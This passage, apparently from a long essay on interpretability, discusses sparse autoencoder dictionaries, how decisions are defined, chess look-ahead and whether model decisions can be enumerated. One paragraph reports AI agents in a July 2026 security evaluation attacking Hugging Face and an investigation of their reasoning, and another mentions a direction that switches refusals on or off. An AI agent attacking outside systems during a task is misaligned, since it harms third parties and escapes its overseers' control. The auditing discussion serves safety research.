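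This recovers much of the signal but less of the list of features, because if only the plane recurs, no set of individual entries for it is the right one. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Stability across seeds is also limited evidence, because every run minimises the same loss and a distortion that lowers the loss will tend to reappear. For example, nine "colour and shape" latents could appear in every run and still obscure the six underlying features.

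### Different designs find different things

The features a dictionary lists depend on its design as well as on the seed. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each type of SAE has a built-in assumption about how a model arranges its concepts, and that this assumption follows from the region of activation space in which a latent can fire.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept cleanly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. This fails for concepts that depend on both the length and the direction of the activation, or that lie around a circle, as the days of the week do. A TopK latent is active only when it is among the k largest, which gives its region a more flexible shape and lets it separate concepts by angle. But TopK's fixed number of active latents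 is a poor fit when some concepts need more dimensions than others. For example, a single direction can be enough to represent whether a statement is true, while the days of the week take up a plane.

Hindupur and colleagues built a new SAE design, SpaDE, to handle both kinds of variation, and used it to find concepts that the standard designs had missed. In their view, an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". They expect no single design to work best for every model, because the right design depends on how concepts are arranged in the model, which researchers mostly don't know in advance.

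Even under ideal conditions, which features an SAE recovers can depend heavily on its design. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a similar design that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch instead of for each activation, recovered 3 out of 3,200. Yet BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would accept as a reasonable reconstruction.

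In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. A reconstruction loss favors common features because they account for most of the variance. This bias is a problem if a full list is meant to expose unforeseen dangers, since a dangerous feature might well be rare. However, the features in this experiment had random directions, and those in a real model may be easier or harder to find.

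### Features that are curves

The discussion so far assumes that a feature is a direction. Some concepts seem to take a more complicated form, which a dictionary of directions can represent only in pieces.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied concepts that vary continuously, including temperature, age and colour, in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the activations lie along curves or curved surfaces (manifolds), with similar values close together. This shape seems to affect the model's outputs. When they moved an activation gradually from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the probabilities of the relevant outputs also changed smoothly.

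A dictionary can represent a curve in more than one way. At one extreme, the same few latents fire at every point on the curve and only their strengths vary, so they serve as shared coordinates. At the other, each latent covers one short stretch. The researchers could produce both on artificial data by varying how many latents were active at once. In real models they mostly saw a mixture, which they call dilution, where many latents cover overlapping stretches of different lengths.

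*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plainer account of the same work by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, uses temperature as an example. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the curve, and one about extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither latent represents temperature, and the list of labels doesn't show that the two belong to one structure.

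Curves would also explain some of the disagreement between seeds, since a curve can be cut into overlapping stretches in many equally good ways. Bhalla and colleagues see this as a partial defence of SAEs. They argue that the dictionary has kept the geometry and that the mistake is reading its latents one at a time. They propose grouping latents by whether they tend to fire together or exclude each other, and doing so recovered known curves in Llama 3.1 8B and found new ones.

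If Bhalla and colleagues are right, the entries worth listing are groups of latents. It may be possible to enumerate those too, but the groups have no predefined boundaries, because latents in the diluted regime often take part in several structures. For that reason, they consider the grouping method unreliable, though the best available.

### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

A label score could be high either because the latent matches a feature that the model learned, or because text is full of patterns and almost any system that processes text will pass some of them on. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities by training SAEs on models with random weights.

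The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced every weight with random noise, and in others they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. They sampled 100 latents from each dictionary, labelled them automatically and scored the labels by fuzzing. The trained version scored better in the smallest models, but the scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest.

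As a control, the researchers gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared, which destroyed any consistent connection between the text and the activations. The labels then scored close to chance. The pipeline's high scores therefore reflected real regularities, but ones already present in the text.

Latents from random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. Standard label scores don't measure this difference, so a latent for the word "the" can score as well as a latent for sarcasm, and probably better.

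Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In one of their baselines for Gemma-2-2B, each latent started with a random direction and training could move it only slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Labels for these latents scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal dictionary. The two dictionaries also scored similarly on tests of whether individual latents track known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and of targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

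The constraint still leaves room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to something useful, which is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions are usually almost at right angles. The "random" latents may therefore have learned quite a lot. Still, the comparison shows that a dictionary trained freely and one kept close to its random starting point score almost the same on the usual tests.

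Recurrence across runs is a better test than label scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable latents nearly vanished, although the labels could still score well. If a latent has a clear label and turns up in almost every run, there is fairly good reason to think it reflects something the model learned in training.

### Meaning as use

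Even if a dictionary recovered exactly the directions a model computes with, labelling each one separately would still assume that a direction has a fixed meaning, which someone can work out from the passages where it fires. An alternative view, borrowed from Wittgenstein's remarks on language, is that a direction's meaning is its use in the network.

In SAEs for small Pythia models, for example, several latents encode whether a noun is singular or plural when the model matches a verb to its subject across a relative clause ("the keys that the man lost *are*"). A researcher who looked at a dashboard of the passages where each of these latents fires most strongly would often describe them more narrowly. That description would be accurate for those passages, but it would hide that the latents represent grammatical number in this computation.

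A loop counter is a harder case. A program that repeats a step five times needs a variable to count the repetitions. That variable is simple, but it doesn't correspond to any property of the program's input or output. If a model has latents of this kind, labels based on passages will look like noise. Intervention scoring might not help, since increasing the counter could change the output differently for each task. Someone would have to understand the procedure before they could say what the latent does in it.

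No one knows how common such variables are in language models. A latent that responds to Arabic text may play much the same role wherever it fires, in which case one label is enough. But the label may still leave out most of the explanation. Saying that a model has an Arabic latent explains little about how it recognises Arabic, because the latent might depend on the alphabet alone or on grammar as well.

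Enumeration depends mainly on how many latents keep the same use across contexts. Those latents can be labelled individually. The meaning of the others depends on the computation they are part of, so someone has to analyse that computation before labelling them. Listing these features therefore requires the same kind of work as explaining decisions.

### What an imperfect list is good for

Description length may solve the problem of width. Under this criterion, the best dictionary is the one with the smallest total of the bits needed to write it down and the bits needed to record which of its latents fire on each input. This rules out a dictionary with one latent per data point, since writing it down takes as much space as writing down the data.

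For the coloured shapes the answer is less clear. If all nine combinations are equally common, naming a colour and then a shape takes

$$\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 = \log_2 9 \approx 3.17 \text{ bits},$$

exactly as many as naming one of the nine combinations. The smaller dictionary takes less space to write down, so six latents win. But this calculation uses a code that exploits the fact that every object has one colour and one shape. A code that records each latent separately as on or off needs about 5.5 bits per object with six latents and 4.5 with nine, and over enough data the nine win. Description length can exclude absurd widths, but the choice between "blue" and "blue square" then depends on the code.

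Leask and colleagues suggest a more practical approach of trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task. This gives up on a canonical list, but for many purposes that is a very small loss. Bhalla and colleagues, despite their criticism, mention that researchers have used SAEs to debug deployed networks and to identify candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data. In work like this, researchers use the dictionary to find something to look at, then check it with other experiments.

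Disagreement between seeds can be useful for discovery, because a second run may find latents that the first missed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those that recurred most reliably and built a new dictionary from them. After brief further training, the new dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations almost as well.

The defects matter less for showing that a model has a particular feature than for ruling one out. To show that a model represents a particular dangerous concept, researchers need one latent that tracks it and an intervention confirming that the latent affects the model's behavior. That finding holds even if the dictionary omits half the model's other features. But any omission could undermine a claim that the model has *no* such feature. An auditor could read all 131,000 labels in a dictionary and find nothing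 about concealing information from users, even though the model has such a feature. It might be too rare for the dictionary to have learned it, be spread over a dozen latents with harmless-sounding labels, or appear in a dictionary trained with a different seed.

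## What counts as one decision

Every latent in a dictionary has a number, so two researchers with the same dictionary can discuss latent 4,017 without first agreeing on which latent they mean. Because decisions are not numbered, two researchers who set out to explain "the decision to say Austin" could easily end up explaining different things.

### Five things to specify

The phrase refers to a single decision only after someone has specified:

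- the model, including any software around it that affects the choice;
- the context, meaning everything the model has read so far, which may include a developer's instructions that users never see;
- the place in the output, since a model that answers in a full sentence may write "The capital is" before it gets to the city;
- the contrast, such as "Houston" or "Sacramento";
- the rule by which the software picks a token from the model's probabilities.

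The output depends on the picking rule as well as the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.90 and "Houston" 0.03. Software that always takes the most probable token will output "Austin" every time. Software that samples will output "Houston" in about 3 runs out of 100, even though the activations behind that choice are the same in all 100. A random number determines which city a given run produces, so the model's internals can only explain why "Austin" was 30 times as likely as "Houston".

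Even those odds partly depend on the software, which usually divides the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.6, odds of 30 to 1 become $30^{1/0.6}$, or about 290 to 1, with no change inside the model.

### Changing the contrast

The contrast determines which quantity needs explaining. Using the formula for token probabilities, the odds of one token against another depend only on the difference between their scores:

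$$\log \frac{p(\text{Austin})}{p(\text{Houston})} = z_{\text{Austin}} - z_{\text{Houston}}$$

Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. Here is a made-up example in which two features contribute to the scores of three cities:

| | Austin | Houston | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "Texas" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| From "capital" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total score | 7 | 4 | 3 |

"Austin" scores 3 higher than "Houston", entirely because of "capital", and 4 higher than "Sacramento", entirely because of "Texas". These two explanations have nothing in common, even though the model, prompt and output are the same. The second fits what Lindsey and colleagues found when they replaced "Texas" with "California" and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

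Real scores don't split this neatly. If "Austin" got two extra points only when both features were active, those points would count in both contrasts, and removing either feature would lose them.

Philosophers worked out much of this for explanation in general. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question, and a why-question as having three parts:

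$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact to be explained. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of thing counts as a reason. We might ask what led Adam to eat the apple rather than the pear, and answer that Eve offered him an apple. If we ask why he ate it rather than refusing, we want to know his motives.

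The relevance relation matters for models too. "Because the 'Texas' latents fired" and "because the training text often names Austin as the capital of Texas" could both be true answers to a question about the same output and the same contrast. Mechanistic interpretability researchers want the first, but someone trying to correct the training data would want the second.

Van Fraassen also points out that a good answer can make the topic less probable. Suppose a feature takes "Austin" from 0.45 to 0.40 and "Houston" from 0.45 to 0.01, with most of the remaining probability going to words like "located". The feature made "Austin" less likely, but it explains very well why the model said "Austin" rather than "Houston". A method that ranks features by how much they raise the probability of the output would miss this feature.

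The philosopher David Lewis proposed explaining why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton objects with the example of Lewis going to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash was a cause of his going there and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would not explain his choice.

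Someone explaining a language model could make the same mistake. Suppose a latent's only effect is to raise the score of "Austin". It meets Lewis's condition against every other city. But if another latent raises the score of "Houston" just as much, the first latent doesn't explain why "Austin" won. Lipton instead asks for a cause of one outcome that has no counterpart for the other. Researchers therefore have to examine what supported both the losing output and the winning one.

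Lipton argues that when we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we would really like to compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, but we compare him with Jones because that is impossible. Neural networks have a big advantage here, because researchers can come very close to the ideal experiment by running the same prompt twice and changing a single activation in one of the runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible and that researchers can intervene at any point.

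Anyone who asks what would have been different earlier if the model had not said "Austin" has to choose what to change. The "Texas" latents might have been inactive, or the prompt might have been about the largest city. Lipton accepts that questions that run backwards from effect to cause tend to be vague in this way. Naming an alternative output narrows the choice but usually leaves more than one possible change. For example, naming "Houston" rules out many of the changes that would have led to "Sacramento".

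### One output under several descriptions

Philosophers of action have asked a similar question. In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines a man working a pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, replenishing a house's supply and poisoning the people who live there. She asks whether there are as many actions as descriptions. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention*, Anscombe held that one action can be intentional under one description and not under another. With a single blow, Oedipus struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Donald Davidson the related view that an action is something an agent does that was "intentional under some description". Other philosophers count a separate action for each description.

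The output "Austin" also has several descriptions: the model produces a particular token, names a city, answers a question and gets the answer right. On the first view this is one decision, and on the other it is four. There is about as much to explain either way, because each description raises its own why-question. Explaining why the model got the answer right even requires a fact about Texas that lies outside the model.

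### From a token to a plan

So far the decision has been a single token, which is convenient because the model computes it in one pass through its layers. Most of what people want explained is larger. An answer may take many forms, such as "Austin", "It's Austin" or "The capital of Texas is Austin", so its probability is a sum over all the token sequences that express it. The probability of each sequence is in turn a product:

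$$p(t_1, \ldots, t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Each factor comes from a separate pass, and each pass has its own activations to explain.

In a tool call, the model writes a command for other software to run. One token may determine whether a file gets deleted, while the tokens after it just complete the command. But the model may have settled on deletion hundreds of tokens earlier, when it wrote that the old files were in the way. Tracing the token that names the command might then show only that the model was following its own earlier text.

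*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence as the unit for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps. The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to generate one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics questions. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

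A simple way to find the important sentences is to interrupt the model before and after each one and make it answer immediately. Calculations matter most by this measure because they shift the forced answer the most, but an earlier sentence may have made the calculation inevitable.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore also let the model continue. For each sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence $T$ in its place. They then discarded the cases where $T$ meant much the same as $S$ and measured how far apart the two sets of final answers were:

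$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ in place of } S)\ \big\|\ p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. On this measure, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model reversed an earlier step. So where the answer seems to be decided depends on whether the experiment lets the rest of the solution vary.

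In a third test, the researchers blocked later tokens from attending to one sentence and measured how much each later sentence's predictions changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial agreement, given that blocking measures a sentence's direct effects while resampling measures its total effect, with a lot of random noise. Even so, the two methods can still often disagree about which sentence led to which.

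The researchers chose questions that the model got right 25% to 75% of the time, and left out sentences written after it had practically settled on an answer. Their method works best while the answer is still uncertain. Because they sampled at a temperature of 0.6, the method explains a shift in the distribution of answers rather than the answer from a single run.

Long runs by AI agents are harder still. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined, among other things, the agents' reasoning and how it evolved over the incident. The evidence was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, plus more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens,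 so the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read them and could check only some of that work. The investigators had no access to the main model involved, so they could not rerun its decisions as Bogdan and colleagues did. An investigation of this kind can establish what reasons the agents wrote down, but whether those reasons produced the behaviour is a separate question.

### Reasons that no latent represents

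A model that chooses A over B must at some point contain a variable that corresponds to choosing A. That variable records the decision but may reveal nothing about the reasons for it, and finding it may add little to what we learn from watching the model's behavior. It can still be useful. For example, researchers have found a direction in some models that mediates whether they refuse a request, and can use it to turn refusals on or off. But this doesn't mean they know why a model refused a particular request.

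The record of a decision can be very different from the reasons for it, as in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves, estimates how good the resulting positions are and returns most often to the promising moves. It then plays the move the search visited most. If move A has 700 visits and move B has 200, those counts record the decision. The reason might be that a search 200 moves deep found better positions after A. That reason is spread over a huge number of evaluations, and perhaps no part of the program represents it.

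A system can behave as if it follows a rule without containing any statement of the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. Some knowledge has to be tacit. If a chess program looked up how knights move, it would still need a way to apply what it found, and it can't keep looking up instructions for following instructions forever.

If a model's reasons are tacit, even a perfect dictionary would leave them out, though they may still be explainable. Someone with a log of AlphaZero's search could work out which continuations favoured a particular move and what would have happened without them. This explanation would describe the search in one position, and no dictionary entry written in advance could replace it.

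But AlphaZero's search is ordinary program code wrapped around a network, so it doesn't show that networks themselves have tacit reasons of this kind. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a similar engine, with its search turned off. Its network picks a move in one pass and keeps a separate activation for each square. To test whether the network only reacts to familiar patterns or also represents future moves, they used about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not.

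In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers changed a small detail of each position that affects which move is best, then copied the activation for one square from the altered position into the original run. In the tenth layer, copying the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential of the squares not directly involved in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

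A simple probe could also read the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the weights were random. So the network does explicitly represent part of the reason for the knight move, which is that the rook will then go to h4. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, though this varies a lot between positions.

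These results count against the idea that a network's reasons are always tacit. But Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle and already knew which line was best. They did not test whether the network compares lines, the part of AlphaZero's reasoning that seemed hardest to locate.

Finding a reason represented in a network also doesn't establish that the network acted on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the last stage of the same network to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have picked if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these positions, with somewhat smaller effects. Most of the right moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

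Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. When they pushed the activations away from safety, the network found the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. Without that push, the network had represented a good reason for the right move but played another. A researcher who found only the look-ahead would have explained a move the network did not play.

### Comparing like with like

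The contrast between features and decisions could simply come from comparing two different sorts of thing. A feature is a type, something that can occur on many prompts. A decision, as defined here, is an instance, something that happens once in a given context. A fair comparison would stay within one column of this table:

| | Type | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The "Texas" latent | Its firing on the Dallas prompt |
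| Decisions | Naming the capital of the state that contains a given city | Saying "Austin" on the Dallas prompt |

Saying that features can be enumerated and decisions can't compares kinds of features with individual decisions. Individual firings of a feature are no easier to list in advance than individual decisions, and if "naming the capital" is a kind of decision, it can be listed before the model is given a prompt about Dallas.

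The comparison is also unfair because a latent's label describes when the latent fires, while people usually want to know *why* a model made a decision. Either event is easy to detect by reading a number off the dictionary or the output, but hard to explain. Finding out why the "Texas" latent fired takes the same kind of work as finding out why the model said "Austin".

Some researchers already think of explanation at the level of types. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's faithfulness over a whole distribution of inputs, as the extent to which the intermediate steps it predicts match the model's activations on those inputs. They want to explain how a model generalises, and they value explanations that compress what they describe. If the distribution contained only the Dallas prompt, a complete list of the activations from that run would match perfectly but wouldn't compress anything.

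The weak point in this argument is whether kinds of decision exist before someone groups the instances. Once training ends, latent $i$ fires on an activation $\mathbf{x}$ exactly when $f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0$, so no one has to judge whether a new input belongs to it. The model has no such rule for "naming the capital of a state". Someone wrote that description, and it may cover decisions the model makes in different ways, such as the two-step route and the shortcut on the Dallas prompt. The grouping also depends on which alternative the decision is compared with. Saying "Austin" rather than "Houston" belongs with decisions that pick a capital from the cities of one state, while saying "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" belongs with decisions that pick a state from a set of capitals.

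Bogdan and colleagues used a language model to sort every sentence into one of eight predefined categories, such as planning, recalling a fact or checking a result. The categories were informative, since planning sentences mattered more on average than calculations. But they describe what a sentence does in the text. Two planning sentences may come from different mechanisms, and the category doesn't determine how much either one matters.

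Dictionaries are open to a similar objection. Training also does a kind of grouping when it produces latents, and the result changes with the dictionary's width, design and random seed. Researchers list latents anyway, so an imperfect grouping of decisions shouldn't be ruled out either. They could group a large sample of decisions by mechanism, freeze the groups and write a rule that assigns new decisions to them, so that the list exists before the next prompt arrives.

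Some of the mechanisms such a grouping would look for clearly exist before anyone groups anything. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in the chess network that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. The head is part of the weights, so it existed before they picked any puzzles. It is much less clear which decisions should be grouped under it. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the link between those two squares was the strongest of the head's 4,096 links. Removing that link lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in just over 10% of them. Someone would have to choose a cut-off to determine which puzzles count as decisions made by this mechanism.

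The cut-off might not matter much, since latents need thresholds too. It matters more whether a rule can assign a new decision to a kind without a full analysis of that decision. Suppose researchers find a "capital of the state" kind using prompts about Texas and California, and it correctly predicts what happens when they swap the state in prompts about Ohio. That would be good evidence that the kind reflects something in the model, and they could label it once. If they had to trace each Ohio prompt to know whether it belonged, the list of kinds would save them very little work.

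## Counting possible decisions and the cost of explaining them

The simplest argument against listing individual model decisions is that the list would be far too long. Unless decisions are grouped into kinds, it would need a separate entry for every context in which the model could produce an output.

### The argument from numbers

The argument has three premises:

1. A decision belongs to one particular context, so changing a single token of the prompt creates a new decision.
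2. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length.
3. To enumerate decisions, someone has to deal with each of them separately.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The number of prompts that are exactly 20 tokens long, or about one sentence, is therefore

$$50{,}257^{20} \approx 10^{94}.$$

Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling latents would cost $200 per million. At that price, labelling one decision for each of these prompts would cost about $2 \times 10^{90}$ dollars. Most of the prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be $10^{20}$ prompts, and the labels would cost 20 quadrillion dollars.

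Counting combinations of latents gives an even larger number. The biggest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The number of ways to choose 300 of them is

$$\binom{33{,}554{,}432}{300} \approx 10^{1643}.$$

Leaving out the 65% of latents that never fired in the researchers' sample only reduces this to about $10^{1506}$.

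This second figure exaggerates the variety of decisions. A model computes its activations from the prompt, so 20-token prompts can't produce more sets of active latents than there are 20-token prompts. With a vocabulary like GPT-2's, prompts would have to be about 350 tokens long for there to be as many of them as there are sets of 300 latents. Many latents also respond to subjects that rarely come up together, so many combinations are unlikely. The number of prompts is the better measure, and it is still too large to enumerate.

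The first two premises are true. The third is doubtful, because people often describe enormous collections without going through each member.

### Activations are just as numerous

If the argument worked for decisions, it would also work for activations. Every 20-token prompt produces an activation at its last position, so a single layer could have up to $10^{94}$ such activations. Yet a dictionary can describe any of them, at least roughly, as a sum of a few hundred listed directions. *Interpretability as Compression* treats an SAE as a lossy compression algorithm (one that discards some detail) for communicating explanations of activations.

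The explanation is much longer than the prompt. Specifying 20 tokens takes about 312 bits, and anyone with the model could recompute the activation from them. Specifying which 300 latents are active takes about 5,460 bits, even before recording how strongly they fire. The longer description is useful because the same latents recur in other descriptions. If the "Texas" latent means the same thing in every set it belongs to, one label is enough.

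Decisions would be just as easy to summarise if each active latent always changed every token's score by an amount that depended only on how strongly that latent was active. Researchers could then record one number for each pair of latent and token, and work out any decision by adding up the active latents' contributions. For a dictionary of this size and a vocabulary like GPT-2's, the table would have about 1.7 trillion numbers, which would fit on a few hard drives.

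But a model's later layers do more than add, since how much "Texas" contributes to "Austin" depends on whether the prompt asks for a capital. So the comparison with activations shows that large numbers don't rule out a summary, but it doesn't provide a summary of decisions.

### A complete list of chess endings

In a small enough domain, people have listed every decision. A chess endgame tablebase records the result of every position with a given number of pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. On the chess site Lichess, revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had finished a free tablebase for all positions with seven pieces, counting the kings. It covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position.

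A program builds the tables backwards from checkmate. It first marks the positions in which a player is checkmated, then those in which a player can move to a position that is lost for the opponent, then those in which every move leads to a position the opponent can win, and so on. Any position still unmarked at the end is a draw. To choose a move, a chess engine looks up the positions it could move to and picks one with the best result.

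The tablebase meets all four conditions of enumeration, if "White wins" counts as a label. Every entry existed before anyone reached the position in a game. Each position has its own label, a program can check any label against the positions one move away, and the table includes every position with seven pieces.

The tablebase doesn't explain why a move is good. In the longest seven-piece ending, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (turns by one player) before White makes a winning capture. A player can look up a good move at every turn without finding any plan that connects them. Lichess' *Op1*, which introduces a newer tablebase for some eight-piece positions, gives an example from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. In the ninth game, Black had only one move that would draw, bishop to h1, and this took about thirty years to establish convincingly. The new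 tablebase confirms that every other move loses, but it doesn't explain why the bishop has to go to the corner.

For some purposes, a list of decisions without reasons is enough. A chess rule of thumb can be checked by testing it on every position. Similarly, with a complete list of a language model's decisions and a reliable test for lies, a safety researcher could determine whether the model ever lies without understanding how it works. Listing decisions is therefore a separate problem from explaining them, and showing that a model never does something strictly requires only the list.

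These tables quickly become too big. Adding an eighth piece raises the number of positions about ninetyfold, to $3.8 \times 10^{16}$, and Lichess doesn't expect a full eight-piece tablebase any time soon. The partial one takes up about 69 terabytes. For GPT-2, a table of all three-token prompts would have $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ entries, fewer than the seven-piece tablebase. A table of four-token prompts would have $6.4 \times 10^{18}$, well over a hundred times the number of eight-piece positions, and the Dallas prompt has about ten tokens.

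A partial list can cover many of the cases that arise in practice even if it omits nearly all possible cases. The new tablebase covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way. These make up only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in real games. A list of a model's decisions might likewise cover much of what people ordinarily type, but it would be much less help against someone looking for a prompt outside the list.

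### One rule, several reasons

A short rule can cover any number of cases. Suppose a program lets a user open a file if the user has logged in and is either the file's owner or an administrator. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ stand for these three facts, the rule is

$$f = x_1 \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR } x_3).$$

This one line gives the decision for all eight possible inputs. A rule for 100 yes-or-no facts can be just as short and cover $2^{100}$ inputs, or about $10^{30}$.

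The rule is not the same thing as the reason for a particular decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study a standard formal definition of such a reason. A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a set of facts about the input that settles the output whatever the other facts are. If $S$ is the set of variables, $\mathbf{x}_S$ their values in the actual input, and $\mathbf{z}_{\bar S}$ any values for the remaining variables, then

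$$f(\mathbf{x}_S;\, \mathbf{z}_{\bar S}) = f(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{z}.$$

The whole input always satisfies this definition, so the interesting reasons are minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any variable is removed. For the file program they are:

| Logged in, owner, administrator | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | refuse | not logged in; *or* neither owner nor administrator |
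| 0, 0, 1 | refuse | not logged in |
| 0, 1, 0 | refuse | not logged in |
| 0, 1, 1 | refuse | not logged in |
| 1, 0, 0 | refuse | neither owner nor administrator |
| 1, 0, 1 | allow | logged in and administrator |
| 1, 1, 0 | allow | logged in and owner |
| 1, 1, 1 | allow | logged in and owner; *or* logged in and administrator |

The example has eight inputs, one rule and four distinct reasons. The last input has two reasons, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them. Changing only "owner" or only "administrator" to 0 for that input leaves the decision the same. Someone who tested the variables one at a time might therefore conclude that neither matters, although the user needs to be at least one of the two.

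Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that a single decision with $n$ variables can have on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ minimal sufficient reasons. For example, if all 101 members of a committee vote yes on a motion that needs a majority, any 51 of those votes are a minimal sufficient reason for the result, and there are about $2 \times 10^{29}$ ways to choose them. Yet this vote is easy to understand, so the number of reasons, like the number of possible inputs, is a poor guide to how hard a system is to understand.

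### Whether a short rule exists

The file program has a short rule because somebody wrote it that way. Neural networks learn from examples, and what they learn may have no comparably short description. In a 2018 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Hinton and develop the objection. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. They argue that if a paragraph could explain the model's behaviour, a far smaller model might be able to do the same job. Researchers can summarise a model by its main features, but the summary loses the unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often lie in those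 cases.

I think the objection is strong against one-paragraph explanations and much weaker against long lists.

A dictionary of 34 million latents, with 100 bytes for each label, takes up 3.4 gigabytes. Nobody could memorize it, but people can still search it. A list of kinds of decisions could be just as long and still be useful.

The number of weights also isn't a measure of how many rules a model follows, because some weights store facts. "Find the state, then name its capital" is one rule however many capitals the model has memorised. Nobody knows how much of a large model consists of such facts. Hinton's remark is also compatible with rules that are short when stated in terms of features the network has learned, even if computing those features takes millions of weights. People may have failed to write rules for recognising pedestrians because they had to start from pixels.

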